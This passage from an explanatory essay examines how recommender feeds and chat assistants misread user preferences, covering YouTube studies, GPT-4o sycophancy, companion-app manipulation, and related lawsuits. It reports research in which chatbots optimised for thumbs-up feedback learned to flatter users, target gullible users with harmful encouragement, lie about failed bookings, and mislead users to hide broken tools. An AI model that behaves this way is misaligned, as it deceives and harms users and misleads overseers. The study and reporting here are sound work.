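The inference that she was expecting a baby was correct at first but went out of date. This kind of error is hard to avoid because people usually click on things when they become interested and just stop clicking when they lose interest. Suppose, for illustration, that expectant parents click on 10 percent of the baby ads they see and everyone else clicks on 0.5 percent. One click multiplies the odds that someone is expecting by 10/0.5, or 20. Ignoring an ad is much weaker evidence because expectant parents also ignore 90 percent of them. It multiplies the odds by 90/99.5, or about 0.90.

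At that rate, it takes about 30 ignored ads to cancel out one click. A company that learned only from clicks would have to show a bereaved mother about 30 more ads for baby products to find out that she no longer wanted them. If it stopped showing them, it would learn nothing more about whether she wanted them. Brockell's post about the stillbirth was far better evidence than ignored ads, but a system can use such a post only if it is designed to detect bad news.

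Experiments on YouTube show the same asymmetry. In the study by Liu and colleagues, some accounts only refreshed the homepage after the first phase, and their topic's share of recommendations did not fall. Recommendations for an interest fade faster when another interest replaces it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) switched automated accounts from far-right videos to moderate ones in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

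A company could instead let every inferred interest fade with time. Mozilla found that bad recommendations became less common over the weeks in every group, and suggests that YouTube may be fading interests in a similar way. The right speed is hard to choose, as it is with a thermostat's learning rate. Fast fading would have spared Brockell some ads, but it would also erase a skier's interest in skiing every summer.

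### How much is the user's own choice?

Feedback loops matter less if people would have chosen the same things without recommendations. Counting clicks on recommendations can't show whether they would have. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks for winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat next anyway.

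The question has been most contentious for political videos on YouTube. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) found that people who at first commented only on milder channels consistently went on to comment on far-right ones. This finding doesn't show that recommendations caused the change.

Browsing records suggest causes other than recommendations for far-right viewing on YouTube. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analysed what 309,813 Americans watched on desktop computers from 2016 to 2019. People came to far-right videos from a page outside YouTube 41 percent of the time, and from another YouTube video 36 percent of the time. They came to videos from left-leaning channels from another YouTube video 40 percent of the time. Far-right videos were no more common late in a viewing session than early on.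 They would have been more common later if recommendations were steadily leading people towards them.

The researchers could not see which videos YouTube had recommended. They also did not count the YouTube homepage as a source of recommendations, although it is full of personalised ones and led to 8 percent of far-right views. Recommendations could therefore account for up to about 44 percent of those views, and possibly more if videos were playing in background tabs.

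The 2023 experiment addressed this problem by recording the recommendations. Groups of automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. In each group, one account then continued with what that person had watched next, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had, and the difference was largest for people who watched the most far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it. They limit this conclusion to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm.

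Other audits had found that following recommendations leads to more extreme videos. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to explain how both findings could be true. The simulated recommender suggests items that similar users have chosen. When simulated users started with one far-right item and then picked at random from the suggestions, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 percent in 20 steps. When users picked what they liked, they chose extreme items no more often than they would have from the whole catalogue. Most people don't want such items, so they ignore them and the system recommends fewer. The paper presents this as a possible explanation, not a realistic model of YouTube.

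These studies are good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations routinely turn moderate viewers into extremists, but weaker evidence about the other effects of a feedback loop. In the 2023 experiment, "preference" means the difference between what a person watched and what an account following recommendations watched. The person's own history may include videos that YouTube recommended, and recommendations may have influenced their tastes before the experiment began. The measure also treats viewing as evidence of what people want, but someone who seeks out every sad video they watch may still wish they had stopped sooner.

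The results may not apply to TikTok either, where people mostly watch what the feed plays next instead of choosing from a page of suggestions. Automated accounts can test this only if they behave like people, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that they often behave artificially. It also found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and their findings soon went out of date.

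## Chat assistants trained on their users' approval

Training a chatbot on explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up under an answer, can also go wrong, though it should avoid some of the problems with clicks and viewing time. Viewing time can accumulate while a user is asleep, for example, whereas a thumbs-up has to be pressed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people, and the company partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

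Researchers call this fault sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that a sycophantic model may exploit "quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers.

### How approval becomes training

A chatbot starts out as a language model that predicts text. Its developers show it examples of good answers, and then usually train it on people's judgments:

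1. People judge answers. Paid annotators compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, or users press a thumb under a single answer.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these judgments and gives each new answer a score.
3. The chatbot writes many answers, and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

When the judgments are comparisons, developers commonly fit the scores so that

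chance that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two equally popular answers get the same score. If 70 percent of people choose A, its score is about 0.85 higher than B's.

Suppose someone plans to open a bakery. They expect 60 customers a day to spend $8 each, 25 days a month, which would bring in $12,000. Their costs would be $14,000. They ask a chatbot what it thinks. One answer praises the idea and their courage, and the other points out that the bakery would lose $2,000 a month. The approval rates here are invented:

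| Answer | Approve straight away | Would approve a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 70% | 20% |
| Correct but unwelcome | 45% | 80% |

A reward model trained on the first column would correctly predict that flattery gets more approval, and training the assistant with that model would make flattering answers more common. The error is treating a rating given in a pleasant moment as the user's considered judgment of the advice. The company would have to ask the same people a year later to get the second column.

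Real users seem to rate flattery highly. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 1,604 people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

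### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users quickly complained about unearned praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes one user who, as a joke, asked for an opinion on a plan to open a cafe serving soggy cereal. ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

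OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on May 2, 2025, with more detail. The update had combined several changes, including changes to memory and to the use of feedback and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

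Two changes that are harmless separately could together make a model favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal and another change each favour flattery by 2 points. The honest answer still wins by 1 point if only one change is made, but loses by 1 if both are. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights of its signals or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, and it called its explanation an "early assessment". Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that the teams investigating the failure found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

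Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations it required before a release measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines said the model should avoid it. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to trust the users over the testers, and later called this "the wrong call".

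Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions on users, and the one staff called HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. By then, how often users returned had become an important measure at the company. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language.

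Three employees said this team had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI said hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the employees are right, at least some staff had identified the problem before the release, rather than just sensing that something was off.

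The user trial was unlikely to reveal the fault. It measured thumbs presses, side-by-side choices and usage, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on the first of these whether or not its answers are good. Return visits did not reveal the fault either, although in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of feeds, users rely on their considered judgment to decide whether to come back. Someone whose bakery has not yet opened has no reason to stop asking for advice, because they have not yet seen how it works out.

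Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. That version, called GG internally, dated from late March and was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not restore an older version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Since March, Altman had been receiving strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. So the April update made an existing problem worse, and withdrawing the update did not solve it.

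OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B tests looked good. It said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and let volunteers try some versions early. It also said it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

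### When two users in a hundred are enough

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the GPT-4o update, showed that training on thumbs-ups could produce much more extreme behaviour than that update did. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the simulated users talked with the chatbot and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained it on that feedback. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

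| Conversation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To lie about the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
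| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

It isn't surprising that a chatbot learns to encourage harmful urges if every user rewards it for it. The researchers therefore also tested the first setting with a more realistic mix of users, in which as few as 2 percent could be swayed into approving bad advice. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate answers.

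Suppose that, of 100 users with a harmful urge, 98 give a thumbs-up only to good advice and two only to encouragement to act on the urge.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 98 |
| Encourages everyone | 2 |
| Encourages the two and advises the rest | 100 |

Training for approval favours the third policy, even though it gains only two thumbs-ups. A company that checked a random sample of ten conversations would miss both harmful ones about four times in five.

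The chatbot needs some way to recognise gullible users in order to target them. The researchers gave it a description of each user's character, and the result held even when the descriptions did not say that the user was gullible. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about them and can learn only what pleases annotators on average.

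The researchers then tried two kinds of safeguard. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even at 75 percent of the data, this did little to stop the chatbot encouraging harmful urges, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests. Those tests were already poor at finding the problem, since training on user feedback often left sycophancy and toxicity scores unchanged. When only 2 percent of users were easily influenced, the scores matched those of the original model.

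The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would eventually discover a false booking, but they might never realise that the question about the weather was meant to hide a broken tool.

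Williams and colleagues also let some of the trained models write out their reasoning before answering. The models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This written reasoning may not reflect how the models produced their answers, but it could reassure a reviewer.

The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers accept that one of their settings is unrealistic, because in it people enjoy the harmful thing they try and then rate the chatbot more highly. They reply that their argument requires only a small minority of real people to give this kind of feedback, which seems plausible. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human judgments became better at misleading real evaluators about whether an answer was correct. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated their experiments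 with Google's Gemma 2 models, of up to 27 billion parameters, but these are all small by the standards of late 2026.

The GPT-4o update and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues later supported the milder part of the result, since both suggest that real users reward flattery. Neither showed whether a deployed chatbot had learned to identify vulnerable users and treat them differently.

### What an assistant remembers

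An assistant with a memory stores facts or summaries from earlier conversations and adds some of them to the model's input. This saves people from repeating themselves, but the assistant has to determine when a fact is relevant.

If someone asks for vegetarian recipes because a friend is coming to dinner, the assistant may note that the user likes vegetarian food and leave meat out of their meal plans from then on. The thermostat made the same mistake with the pregnant visitor, but here the user may have mentioned the friend, and the assistant lost that fact when it shortened the conversation to a note. Even an accurate note can do harm if the assistant uses it where it isn't wanted. A user who once said they were anxious about money may not want the assistant to consider that every time they ask about holidays.

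Memory can also make an assistant more agreeable. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain et al., 2025) examined this using two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people. Models tended to agree with people more when given this context, and a stored profile of the user had the largest effect. But some models also became more agreeable after reading invented conversations unrelated to the user, so part of the increase may come from having a long conversation to read rather than from learning about the person.

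Jain and colleagues separately measured how far models adopted a user's point of view. This increased only when the model could correctly infer the user's views, so an assistant that understands its users better may also be better at telling them what they already think. That is useful when someone asks which film to watch, but less useful when they ask whether they were unfair to their sister.

Williams and colleagues raise the more extreme possibility that someone could, perhaps unintentionally, train an assistant through their feedback and a product's memory to behave harmfully only towards a person with their profile. General tests would miss this because they would not use that profile. This is speculation, and the researchers did not observe it.

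### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, so the company has a particular interest in long conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) analysed how chatbots responded to 1,200 goodbyes from users across six of the most downloaded companion apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.ai. Roughly four in ten responses contained an emotional appeal. Some of these made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described the chatbot as physically holding the user back.

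De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. The appeals increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The average effect was smaller, and the baseline was low because most people leave after saying goodbye.

People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they enjoyed the conversation. A system that counted their extra messages as approval would be wrong, since they had just said they wanted to stop. The appeals also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, so a company that used them could lose the customers it was trying to keep. The audit doesn't establish whether developers wrote these replies into the models' instructions or the models learned them in training.

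OpenAI had encountered the risks of companion apps years earlier. In 2020, Replika was using one of its language models, and some users later wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to allow this. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, thought it was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

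### After GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare the two models. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. Newer models have replaced GPT-5, so these results are a poor guide to how sycophantic ChatGPT was in late 2026.

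Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI responded by letting people choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

It is hard to say how many people sycophancy has harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users, which would be 560,000 out of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of those people would have been ill anyway, so neither number measures the harm ChatGPT caused.

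OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had earlier surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more.

### What the states allege

State attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about a rise in sycophantic and delusional answers from chatbots. Several states later went to court, and in June 2026 Florida became the first to sue OpenAI. According to Shanley's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that the company built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" in order to increase engagement and subscription revenue. Later that month, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, which is a demand for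 information and not an accusation, on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They mainly claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and make them dependent. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The suits are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent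 investigations.

Texas followed with its own suit against OpenAI on October 23. It wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to require a court-appointed expert to approve new models, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, was in a close race for the US Senate at the time.

The suits are recent, and the states have yet to prove these claims in court. OpenAI has admitted that the April 2025 update was sycophantic, that it released the update despite its testers' doubts, and that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The states also have to show that OpenAI deceived people about such problems. The evidence from April is mixed on their further claim about engagement. Good usage figures counted in the update's favour, but OpenAI still withdrew it within days.

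OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter safeguards. It also wants states to make policies for the whole industry rather than for one company.

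*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports two figures from the company. Nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and on average they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it. Both figures may be right, but they describe typical users, and the states are mainly concerned with unusual ones. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one used it for eight hours, the average would be 14.7 minutes.

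## How far commercial incentives explain the failures

The states suing OpenAI say it designed ChatGPT to manipulate people into using it more. OpenAI says it relied too heavily on short-term feedback. Both accounts could be partly right, and there are similar disputes about many of the products whose makers misjudged their users. One way to approach these disputes is to ask whether a company that cared only about its users' welfare would have made the same error with the same data. If so, the profit motive isn't needed to explain the error.

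Nobody can run this experiment, so these answers are judgments:

| Case | Would a caring company have made the same error? | Main reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest learns a guest's temperature | Probably | The thermostat had no record of the guest | A caring company might have let owners mark a change as temporary |
| Xcel locks thermostats | Probably not | Xcel was protecting the grid and had not inferred that anyone wanted a hot house | A power cut would have hurt the same customers |
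| Operator buys eggs | Probably | OpenAI had trained the agent to ask first and had little to gain from the order | A caring company might have waited for a more reliable agent |
| Facebook rewards angry reactions | At first, perhaps; by 2019, probably not | Choosing an emoji takes more effort than a like, but staff later linked "angry" to harmful posts | Managers' recorded reason for keeping equal weights was caution |
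| TikTok repeats distressing videos | At first, probably | Long viewing looks like interest to any company that records it | TikTok may know more about the harm than it has published |
| OpenAI releases a flattering GPT-4o | Possibly | Users in the trial seemed to like it | Some testers had doubts, and return visits had become an important measure |

TikTok reportedly withheld protective changes from an internal comparison group, which could be evidence for or against a commercial motive. A company that cared about its users would also need a comparison group to learn whether the changes worked, but it would stop withholding them once it knew they did.

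A weakness of the test is that it holds the data fixed, even though companies choose what data to collect. "Probably" in the Nest row means that the inference was reasonable given the thermostat's records, not that those were the best records to keep.

Commercial incentives can affect inference in at least three ways. A company can measure the behaviour that earns it money, design screens that produce the behaviour it wants, or discover an error and leave it uncorrected because the error is profitable.

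### Measuring what earns money

In August 2026, four US states took Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to trial in Oakland, California. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profits before safety when designing its products. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his statement that Meta focused on how often and how long people used its products, even if this harmed their mental well-being. He said of Meta that if people step away, "they are not going to make any money". Béjar knew the company from the inside, but he is also a longstanding critic. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended Meta's record on child safety in the same court.

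Meta sells its users' attention to advertisers, which gives it a reason to count the minutes they spend on its apps, but a company with no advertisers might count minutes too because they are easy to record. Nest sold each thermostat once and earned nothing extra when somebody turned the dial, yet it still learned people's preferences from the dial instead of asking them whether they were comfortable.

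Advertising explains why feeds use time spent as a measure of preference better than it explains why they learn from behaviour at all. A feed could learn from behaviour and still give little weight to how long people spend on it. When revenue depends on that time, managers have a reason to trust it as a measure of what people want, and less reason to pay for research that might show otherwise.

### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

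A company can also influence the behaviour itself. Amazon Prime is a paid membership that renews automatically and includes faster delivery. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it enrolled people in Prime without their informed consent and made it hard to leave.

Amazon offered Prime to many customers while they were buying something else. If they chose a delivery option that didn't require Prime, Amazon showed them another page promoting the membership before they could finish the order. To decline, they had to press a button labelled "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The settlement requires Amazon to replace that button, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. A hurried shopper who wanted free delivery and had no opinion about memberships could easily press the other button.

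Amazon also took customers' billing details before telling them all of Prime's terms. A US law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires sellers to disclose the terms first. Amazon argued that it disclosed them when it obtained consent to use the billing details. On September 17, 2025, Judge John Chun rejected this argument and held that "no reasonable jury could find in favor of Amazon" on the point, Courthouse News reports. The FTC's claims about consent and cancellation still had to go before a jury.

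People who tried to cancel had to reconfirm their decision three times, according to another law firm, Goodwin (2025). Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's long poem about a long war. MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules* adds that Amazon revised the process shortly before the FTC filed its complaint, but the agency alleged that problems remained.

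Some Amazon employees knew that people were joining by accident. TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* reports that, in documents the FTC obtained, they wrote that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and called leading people into unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". The FTC picked these remarks to support its case, so they don't show how many people at Amazon agreed, but they make it hard to believe that the company mistook every sign-up for a wish to join.

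Amazon and the FTC settled on September 25, 2025, a few days after the jury trial began. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It must state Prime's terms clearly, get express consent before charging anyone, and offer a way to cancel that is not "difficult, costly, confusing or time consuming". Claims Journal's *Amazon, FTC Reach $2.5 Billion Deal in Prime Subscription Case* (2025) reports that the order lasts ten years. Two executives must also comply with it for three years, but don't have to pay anything.

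Some customers who joined between June 2019 and June 2025 qualified for automatic refunds of up to $51. Amazon also had to set up a claims process for more than 30 million others who may have been affected, according to FOX 13's *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges*. That figure counts everyone who could be eligible, including people who may have wanted their memberships. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. It said that the company and its executives "have always followed the law", in a statement quoted in Smith's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (2025).

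### What a subscription can reveal

Suppose 1,000 shoppers see an offer for a paid membership, and 300 of them want it (all the numbers here are invented). If the offer is clear, 90 percent of the 300 join, along with 2 percent of the other 700, who press the wrong button. If the offer is confusing, 95 percent of the 300 join, and so do 30 percent of the 700. Cancelling is easy in the clear version, so 60 percent of the accidental members leave each month, compared with only 10 percent in the confusing version.

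| | Clear offer, easy to cancel | Confusing offer, hard to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| New members who want the service | 270 | 285 |
| New members who don't | 14 | 210 |
| Share of new members who want it | 95% | 58% |
| Accidental members left after three months | 1 | 153 |

The confusing version brings in 211 more members, but only 15 of them want the service. A manager who took membership as a revealed preference would think the new page was a great success. Waiting to see who stays would not help much, because even if everyone who wants the membership keeps it, more than a third of the members remaining after three months never meant to join.

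How much members use the service is also a poor guide to whether they meant to join. Claims Journal notes that Prime members spend more and shop more often than other customers. But frequent shoppers have more reason to join, and someone who joined by mistake may still use the fast delivery they have paid for.

Joining Prime is better evidence that a customer wants the membership when the screen is neutral. Someone who wants it is 45 times as likely to join as someone who doesn't in the clear version, but only about three times as likely in the confusing one. Amazon could have improved its evidence without collecting any new data by labelling the buttons plainly. A company that cared only about its customers would have done so, which makes Prime a clearer case of bad incentives than anything in the first table.

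The Prime case does not necessarily involve a misinference, though. If managers knew that many sign-ups were accidental, they drew no false conclusion. A misinference occurs when other people or software use the membership figures as evidence of what customers want.

### Errors that companies know about

To show that a company kept an error for profit, an outsider would need evidence that someone there knew about the error, that the company could have fixed it, and that managers refused in order to protect revenue. The FTC alleged all three about Amazon Prime, claiming that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier because those changes would have hurt profits. The case settled before a jury decided whether this was true.

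Commercial incentives explain Facebook's handling of angry reactions less well. Managers rejected a fix in 2019, apparently out of caution, and the error may have earned the company nothing, since users' activity reportedly did not change once Facebook stopped counting those reactions. Managers can also keep a harmful measure because they wrongly believe it is profitable, and better evidence might then be enough to change their minds.

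Court cases have also revealed how few young people used Meta's optional protections. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, internal data showed adoption rates below 2 percent for some safety tools, and less than 1 percent of young US users were enrolled in parental supervision. Anyone at Meta who saw these figures knew that the tools weren't reaching most of the people they were for. The figures don't show why Meta left the tools optional. The company might have feared losing viewing time, or thought that teenagers and parents should decide for themselves.

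Senior managers may also know less than their staff. Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* reports that lawyers in Oakland asked Mosseri about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety. The question proves little by itself, but if a company does keep such data from its leaders, it is much harder to establish that they knowingly left an error in place.

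### What regulators and juries have decided

The European Commission and several American courts have considered whether companies design their apps to be addictive. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok rejected the finding and said it would contest it.

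In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission criticised infinite scroll and autoplay, and found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health, including children's. Neither finding is final.

Autoplay affects evidence in much the same way as the Prime buttons. When the next video starts by itself, a view may record only that the person didn't stop it. An app that learns from viewing time treats that view as if the person had chosen to watch by pressing "play".

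The first US jury verdict in a social media addiction case came in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said she had become addicted as a child and that this had made her mental health problems worse. Most of the jurors agreed, and they awarded her $6 million from Meta and Google's YouTube (AsiaOne, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies are appealing (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

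In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated state law thousands of times, and the penalties came to $375 million. In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta disagrees with the verdict. New Mexico had also accused the company of concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation, so the sums don't measure how harmful the feed is.

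The Oakland trial ended in its second week, when Meta agreed on August 26 to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Meta must limit how long teenagers use its apps each day and at night, hide their "like" counts by default, and let an independent auditor check its compliance. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta said that getting this right for teenagers was "an absolute imperative", in a statement quoted by Ortutay and Chan (2026) in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

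The settlement changes little about the feed. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, and Meta must remind them of this four times a year, but the engagement-based feed remains the default. Jennifer King of Stanford University points out that the settlement also leaves infinite scroll in place. Meta will have fewer minutes of teenagers' attention to sell, but it can still rank posts to keep them scrolling until they reach the time limit.

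TikTok also settled, agreeing in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million. In late October and early November, Meta and Snap settled with two teenagers, known as Kadence and Shawna, whose joint trial was about to begin in Los Angeles. TikTok and YouTube had settled with them weeks earlier. The terms are confidential. By then, more than 3,000 cases had been combined in California's state courts and over 3,000 more in federal court, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). As of May, the next federal trial in a school district's case, Tucson Unified's, was due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of the companies.

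These cases are weaker evidence about incentives than the amounts suggest. Companies may settle because they are guilty, but also to keep documents private or because they fear juries. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, especially since it is hard to prove that a specific feature harmed a specific person. He thinks they are settling even cases they might win. The $6 million verdict is therefore better evidence than the $17.1 billion settlement, although it concerns one person and is under appeal.

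### What a better feed would cost

Cunningham and colleagues think that a feed that serves people better can often make more money too. Where it does, companies have no financial reason to avoid it. Their 2024 paper came out of an eight-hour workshop where 18 participants from seven major platforms, three universities and a research institute tried to agree on 20 propositions about ranking. Some of the participants had formerly worked at an eighth platform.

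The paper finds strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, meaning how many people keep using a service. It also finds that companies can increase retention further by adding other signals, such as estimates of a post's quality and users' survey answers about individual posts.

The benefit can be hard to see in a short experiment. Suppose people spend 60 minutes a day on a company's current feed, and 80 percent of them still use it a year later. On a new feed they spend only 54 minutes, but 92 percent stay. A two-week trial would show a 10 percent loss of viewing time. After a year, however, the old feed would average 48 minutes a day per original user, counting those who left as zero, and the new feed would average almost 50. A manager with a quarterly target might still reject the new feed.

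The workshop participants had direct experience of ranking, much of it not public. Those who worked for platforms also had some reason to believe that what is good for users is good for business. Retention is only partial evidence that users benefit, because the students in the TikTok study kept using an app that many of them would have paid to abolish. Cunningham and colleagues accept that changes in ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. If so, a company could make a feed somewhat better or worse for people without noticing.

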